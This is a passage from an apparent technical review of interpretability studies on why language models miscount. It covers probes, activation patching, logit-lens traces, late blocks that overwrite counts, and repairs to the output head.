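| Model | First layer | Total layers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 36 |
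| gpt-oss-20b | 19 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28 | 30 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 49 | 52 |

Linear probes decode the count from the answer state much earlier, at about a quarter of the network's depth. Replacing the whole state there doesn't change the answer, because later layers can gather the information again from the unedited items. The early count may therefore be accurate without determining what the model writes.

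### Skipping ahead in a written list

When a reasoning model lists the records, its progress through the list affects which record it writes next. Shan and colleagues tested this in unnumbered lists by replacing one item's hidden states with those of the next item.

For example, after the model had written its fifth record, the researchers replaced that record's states with those from the sixth. The model would normally write the sixth record next, but it often skipped to the seventh. The predicted skip occurred in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma. When the researchers patched in the record's own states instead, it occurred in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials.

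After a successful skip, the models usually continued from their new place without another edit. The following item was also correct for the new sequence in all 24 Qwen cases and 20 of 21 Gemma cases.

This shows that the patched states control progress through the list, but those states contain a record's city and score as well as any count. A model could skip ahead by finding the record that follows that city in the passage, without representing that it was the sixth. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patches carry both kinds of information.

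The final answer could help separate these explanations. If a model skips one of ten records and lists only nine, a transferred counter would lead it to answer 10, while counting the listed items would lead it to answer 9. Another useful test would be to patch in the sixth item from a passage with different cities, so that the city name could no longer direct the model to the next record.

Other interventions show that reasoning models depend on both retrieving the records and writing them down. Removing the heads that focus on the next record raised the error rate on that record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points when random heads were removed. Removing the next-record heads also made every previously correct final count wrong, but removing random heads raised the failure rate for final counts by 37 and 57 points, so the effect on the next record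 is stronger evidence that these heads have a specific role.

Once the list was complete, the models no longer needed the original records. Setting the records' hidden states to zero left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Doing the same to the written reasoning reduced accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. The final answer therefore comes from the written reasoning.

### Combining partial counts

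Splitting an input into smaller groups could keep each count within the range a model handles reliably, provided the model can add the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shan and colleagues, examines how language models combine partial counts from inputs explicitly split into groups.

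The earlier study by Hasani and colleagues tested a visual version. They drew lines that divided images of 10 to 20 objects into four regions and asked a vision-language model to give the total without written reasoning. With the lines, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. Written reasoning without the lines raised it only to 15.3%.

CountScope also assigned the correct counts a higher probability in the images divided by lines. Across the last three regions, the average was 0.37 with the lines and 0.18 without them. This suggests that the lines helped the model form separate partial counts. But the lines also changed the image, so the experiment doesn't show that the model reached the total by adding those partial counts.

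In a list of two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, CountScope tended to decode 4 from the last apple, although the list contains six apples. The internal count had restarted after the oranges. When only one different item separated the apples, the count continued. A model that skips the adding step and reports the latest partial count would therefore answer 4 for the first list, even if it had counted each group of apples correctly.

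## Where the count is lost before the answer

Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked to count ten apples, although a linear probe can read the right number from its hidden state at the answer position after any layer. Researchers have proposed three explanations for gaps like this. A late block may overwrite the right number with a wrong one, the count may lie in a direction that the output head doesn't read, or the signal that reaches the output may be too coarse to single out one number.

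Each layer adds its output to the answer state, so the model's preference for one number over another is a sum of contributions. Let u₁₀ and u₈ be the output head's rows for the tokens "10" and "8", x the vector that the last prompt token starts with, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ what the attention step and MLP block of layer ℓ add to it. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the score of "10" minus the score of "8" is

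(u₁₀ − u₈) · (x + Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)).

A block with a large negative term in this sum can change the model's answer to "8" without removing the count from the state, so a probe may still decode 10 after that block.

### From 12 to 8 in one block

Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each attention step and MLP block and recorded the highest-scoring number. For ten apples in Llama-3.2-1B, that number was 12 both before and after the attention step in layer 14 of 16. It changed to 8 after that layer's MLP block and stayed at 8 through the remaining layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number settled at the model's wrong answer, 14, at layer 26 of 28. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it settled at 8 at layer 24 of 28. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP block overwrites a correctly encoded count.

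However, in the trace for Llama-3.2-1B, the token "10" never ranked first, though it was among the five highest-scoring tokens from layer 14 onwards. At the input to layer 14, the lens gave 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. With ten apples, the block then changed 12 to 8, replacing one wrong number with another. The same change gave the right answer with eight apples.

The probe's R² of 0.997 at layer 14 means that the state must vary with the length of the list, even though the highest-scoring number is always 12. This contradicts Venkatesh, who infers from the constant 12 that the block receives the same input whatever the length. Comparing the vectors that the block adds for different lengths would show whether its output depends on that variation.

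The lens may also reveal little about what the model has computed by layer 14, since numbers became the top tokens only one layer earlier. When the model correctly counted a list of ten different words, the right answer likewise emerged only in the last two layers, and Venkatesh attributes it to an MLP block there. Late MLP blocks may simply be where this model writes its answers, right or wrong.

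### Removing the block

If one block causes the error, removing its output should restore the right number. Venkatesh replaced the suspected block's output with zeros in both Llama models. In the 3B model, he also replaced it with the block's average output on lists of different words. The table gives the answers for one prompt of each length.

| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
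|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the block corrected none of the wrong answers and made the only right one wrong. The model still answered 8 for nine to eleven apples, so other parts of the network must also bias the output toward 8.

The averaged block in the 3B model gives better evidence of overwriting. Three of the six answers were right and the other three were off by one. The replacement vector was the same for every list, so the differences between answers must come from the rest of the network. It evidently carries a nearly correct count, which the original block shifts towards 14.

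The block's contribution depends on the format of the list. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, the 3B model correctly counted ten, and the block's contribution to the score of 14 relative to 10 fell from +1.75 to between −2.1 and −4.1. Rewording the question as "how many" also gave the right answer, even though the block still added 1.06 in favour of 14, so its contribution is one of several that determine the answer.

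The 1B model's answer depends on which token is repeated. Given ten repetitions, it answered 8 for the words "apple", "cat" and "the" and the letters "a" and "X", but 9 for "7" and the correct 10 for "1" and "0". The 8 is therefore not a general response to ten identical tokens.

### Late changes in other models

Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern when models counted the letters in a word. For about 100 wrong answers, they used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the answer the model eventually gave and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP block of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer by 9, and the last MLP block by 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP block added about 7.5 points and the last attention heads only 0.2. Datta and colleagues call such components negative circuits because they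 work against the right answer.

A widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the end. It is probably near zero in the early layers, where the lens gives little probability to any number, so some later layer must widen it even if the right number was never ahead.

Their patching result does not have this problem. They took prompts on which Qwen2.5-3B favoured the right count and altered the word or letter to change the correct answer. When they copied the output of one last-layer attention head from the original prompt into the altered one, the original answer's score fell instead of rising. The drop was 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. So this head lowers the right answer's score even on prompts where the whole model favours that answer.

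Ait Hou and colleagues come closer to showing that a model can have the right number and lose it before answering. They took lists of 11, 13 and 15 words that models had miscounted, supplied the leading "1" of the answer, and used the lens to compare the right second digit with the wrong one. In Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the right digit was more probable in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it in the late layers. By the end, the wrong digit's probability averaged 77 to 92%, depending on the model.

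Running the same traces on lists of twelve items would be a useful control. If the middle layers also favour 1 over 2 as the second digit for those lists, the lens is showing a general preference for certain digits, not the count.

#### Reversing a late block

Ait Hou and colleagues then tested whether a late MLP block causes these errors. They reversed the sign of the block's output and halved its size, which should turn a push towards the wrong number into a weaker push away from it. To avoid picking a layer that worked only by luck, they chose the best layer on half of a model's failures and measured the result on the other half, over 20 random splits.

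| Model | Failures on 11, 13 or 15 words | Corrected in the held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 102 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 103 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 5.5% |

These rates are much lower than in the group's first small trials, where the same method corrected six of eight failures in Qwen 2.5 32B and about 69% of eight failures in Gemma. The researchers now attribute the Gemma figure to selection.

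The correction also breaks answers that were right. On a set that included lists Qwen 2.5 32B had counted correctly, reversing the block fixed 84 answers and broke 182. In another test, changing the strength of a late block raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. The block seems to affect the balance between even and odd answers. If it were suppressing a correct count, weakening it should have raised accuracy on both even and odd lengths.

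Gemma 2 27B makes the same kind of error as the Qwen models, often replacing an odd number with an even one, but the method hardly helped it. This suggests that similar wrong answers can come from different computations. Ait Hou and colleagues had also predicted almost no effect in Mistral-Small-24B, but the method corrected 28% of held-out failures there.

### Whether the output head reads the count

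The answer could be wrong even if no block pushed it towards a particular number. If the count changes the answer state only in directions orthogonal to the output head's digit rows, the digits' scores are the same for every count.

Garcia concludes that Qwen3-8B stores the count in a direction its output head cannot read. At each layer, he compared the weight vector of a count probe with the output head's rows for numbers. The absolute cosine similarity averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer.

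Such small cosines are normal in 4,096 dimensions, where random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 and a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.016. The count probe is therefore no better aligned with the digit rows than chance, but this doesn't imply that anything pushed the two apart.

Probes for information that the output head uses can align better with its rows. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the corresponding rows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a probe for the answer had a cosine of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for the letters A to D.

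Garcia suggests that training does little to align digits with counts, because most digits in text are used for other things, such as dates and numbered lists. In line with this, training the digit rows on sums such as "3 + 4 = 7" left the cosine near 0.01 and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%.

#### Why the cosine is a poor test

The cosine can also be low when the model counts well. On Garcia's more natural prompts about everyday objects, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% correctly with a cosine of 0.015. Retraining the digit rows on counting prompts raised accuracy to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.0074 to 0.0280, still below the 0.032 that Garcia treats as evidence of a failure to read the count.

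One reason is that, as with steering, the probe's direction need not be the one in which the state moves. If μ_n is the average answer state for count n, then adding one item changes the score of a digit with row u by an average of

u · (μ_{n+1} − μ_n).

Garcia also tried a direction based on such differences between average states in the last layers. Its cosine with the number rows was 0.038, about three times the random average but still small.

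Ait Hou and colleagues found a similar contrast when they intervened. Setting the probe's estimate to the right count in the late layers had no effect. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average states for the right count and the wrong answer corrected at most 33% of failures in Qwen 2.5 32B, 43% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 28% in Gemma 2 27B. But they had to add two to eight times that difference, and the same kind of shift cut Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists it had counted correctly.

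The digit rows are also similar to each other, which adds to the difficulty. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between two digit rows is 0.735, so a change in the state tends to raise or lower the scores of all digits together. To select one digit, the state has to change along the comparatively small differences between the rows.

### What retraining repairs

Garcia tested the explanation by changing parts of the model. The smallest change was to retrain only the 36,864 weights in the output rows for the digits 1 to 9. A larger one used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to them. Garcia applied LoRA to the weights that compute the queries and values in attention, training 7.67 million weights in all.

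| Change to Qwen3-8B | Right digit, when choosing among nine | Right answer in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Attention weights adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

When Garcia allowed the retrained model to generate only digits, it was right 59.2% of the time, so the 0% does not mean that it had no count. In free generation, other tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, outranked the digits.

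The original model has the same problem. In a separate test, Garcia tripled the length of the model's digit rows without changing their direction. The right digit then became the top token in about 26.5% of cases, up from 0% and close to the 26.8% reached when the model could choose only among digits. Much of the failure in free generation is therefore that the model doesn't write a digit at all. Without any repair, the model's measured accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the format and the number of tokens allowed.

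Even when only digits were available, the retrained rows still gave the wrong digit in about 40% of cases, so competition from other tokens can't explain these errors. The rows were right 96.2% of the time on counts of one and two, but only 30 to 51% of the time on counts of four to seven. A probe on an early layer recovered those counts at least 97% of the time.

The count may have become less exact before it reached the output head. At the last layer, the probe's R² was 0.974 before Garcia adapted the attention weights and 0.998 afterwards. If the counts are evenly spread from 1 to 9 and the errors are normal, rounding the probe's estimate would give the right number about 77% of the time before the change and almost always after it. Adapting the attention weights thus seems to give the output head a more exact count, which retraining the nine rows could not do.

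#### What a successful repair can locate

The 83.1% does not establish that attention was at fault, because other repairs also worked. In a comparison with one training run each, adapting only the MLP blocks gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, while adapting the attention queries and values gave 63.5%. The 83.1% is an average over five runs, which ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. Training can evidently correct the answer in several ways, including some that bypass the original fault.

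Retraining the output rows also does not explain why the original rows failed to use the information about the count. The nine new rows, fitted to labelled counts, are a linear classifier, much like a probe that replaces part of the output head, so their success shows only that the final state contains usable information about the count. For example, a late block could have pushed the state towards the wrong digit, and the new rows could have learned to ignore that push.

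The repairs also didn't carry over between formats. Rows trained on everyday descriptions scored 18.0% on the artificial passages, compared with 20.7% without retraining. Rows trained on the artificial passages reduced accuracy in the chat format from 91% to 45.6%. If the head had failed to read one general count direction, correcting that direction should have helped in both formats.

In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a 2026 workshop paper, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Garcia for single-digit counts. They report that the count remains decodable through the last layer, in a subspace perpendicular to the output head's digit weights. A low-rank correction of the head, based on their probes, improved counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models. It changed about 0.001% of each model's parameters and, they report, left general abilities intact. But the correction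 also gives the head a way to decode counts, so its success alone cannot rule out that earlier layers push the output toward a wrong count.

### Counts at the input of the output head

A probe on the final-layer state can at least show whether the count reaches the output head. It does in *RepProbe*, the benchmark of repeated actions in video, where the probe outperformed the models' own answers by a margin that grew at higher counts.

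The models' answers clustered on a few numbers and depended little on the true count. Qwen3-VL-8B was within one of the right count for 62.9% of clips with one to six repetitions, but for only 4.9% of clips with 14 to 20. A program built specifically to count repetitions was within one of the right count for 65.6% of the clips with 14 to 20.

Even with eight video frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error rose from 2.9 at five repetitions to 7.9 at twenty, so a shortage of frames does not explain the decline in accuracy. More frames did help when the number of repetitions stayed the same. At twenty repetitions, the average error of another model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, fell from 14.0 with one frame per repetition to 4.6 with eight.

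These results are evidence against an earlier layer erasing all information about the count. They can't show whether a head decodes the state incorrectly or a late block adds a strong bias towards a particular number, because the count would remain decodable in either case. Ait Hou and colleagues' last-layer probes on lists of words have the same ambiguity.

### A signal too coarse for an exact answer

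The output stage may work properly but receive only a rough estimate. Dai and Fan provide the most direct evidence about what it receives. In their six open-weight models, they identified a subspace of the answer state that determines which number the model writes. Replacing the contents of this subspace with those from another prompt made the model write that prompt's answer, and removing them destroyed the answer.

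The subspace fills over a few late layers, at nearly the same depth whether the model counts items, copies a number from the prompt or retrieves one. Dai and Fan therefore regard it as a general output channel for numbers. If the channel can carry an exact number supplied by the prompt, counting errors probably come from what enters the channel, not from a general inability to write numbers.

Editing the count that a probe finds early in the answer state left the answer unchanged, so that count may never enter this channel. In the three models that responded to edits at the item positions, the answer may come from a separate, rougher estimate at those positions. If so, these models never use the accurate count to produce the answer, so it isn't lost on the way to the output.

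Probes often recover a less exact count near the output, as they did in all six of Dai and Fan's models. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues' probes for letter counts were right more than 90% of the time at individual tokens in the early layers and more than 80% at the end of the word, but less than 80% at the last prompt token. That drop is too small to explain answers near chance, so something else must go wrong in letter counting.

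#### When a preference can override an estimate

A coarse signal would normally produce errors scattered around the right number, whereas many models keep returning to 8, 12 or 14. It can still contribute to such errors if the model also prefers certain numbers. Suppose the output stage has an estimate of exactly 11, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and the model favours 12 over 11 by a factor r regardless of the list. An output stage that weighs the two correctly would answer 12 when

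r > exp(1/(2σ²)).

The factor must exceed about 1.65 when σ = 1, 7.4 when σ = 0.5, and 260 when σ = 0.3. A mild preference can therefore decide the answer when the estimate is rough, but overriding a precise estimate takes an extreme one.

The last-layer probe for Qwen 2.5 32B is off by about 0.3 items, yet the model answers 12 for most lists of eleven words. After the leading "1", it gave the digit 2 a probability of 88.5% and the correct digit 1 a probability of 11.1%. The signal the probe finds, combined with a mild preference for 12, can't explain this. Either the output relies on a less precise signal in the same state, or another part of the network strongly biases the output towards 12.

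### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results for the same set of wrong answers.

| Test | A late block overwrites the count | The head doesn't read the count | The signal is too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, layer by layer | The right number leads, then loses late | The right number rarely leads at any layer | Neighbouring numbers have similar scores |
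| Probe on the last-layer answer state | Can recover the exact count | Recovers the exact count | Often misses by one or more |
| Removing the late block's contribution | Restores the right answer at many lengths | Has little effect | Leaves errors close to the right number |
| Retraining only the output head | Can work, if the new weights cancel the push | Works | Fails to separate neighbouring counts |

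Overwriting is a poor explanation for Qwen3-8B's errors, because the right number usually fails to reach a form the head can read. Garcia applied the lens to the last prompt token and looked for the highest-scoring number from 1 to 20. When the model's answer was right, the right number scored highest at an average of 15.5 of the 36 layers. When the answer was wrong, it scored highest at only 2.4, not much more than the 1.8 expected by chance. Over all prompts, the lens was right 41.6% of the time at its best layer and 38.6% at the last, so the final layers did little net harm.

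Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest case of overwriting, since averaging one block brought every tested answer to within one of the right count. The remaining errors suggest that the signal from the rest of the network was also slightly imprecise, or that other blocks shifted the answer by smaller amounts. Qwen 2.5 32B is an intermediate case. Its last-layer state contains a precise count and its lens traces change late, but reversing a late block corrects only a fifth of the failures tested.

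The explanations can also all be true of the same model, because the score difference is a sum of contributions. Suppose the count raises the score of 10 relative to 8 by 1.5 and a late block lowers it by 2, so the model answers 8. Removing the block would correct the answer, but so would changing the head to double the effect of the count, or changing attention to deliver a stronger signal. Each repair could therefore lead a researcher to a different conclusion about where the fault lies.

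None of these studies applies all four tests to the same wrong answers in one model. Llama-3.2-3B would be a good model to start with, since it writes each of these counts as a single token and already responds to a change in one block. Researchers could record how much each block contributes to the score difference between the right and wrong numbers on several hundred lists, then fit a probe and a new output head to the same final states. Testing both on list lengths and separators not used in fitting would show whether they had found a count that the original head could not decode or had only learned to correct this model's usual errors.
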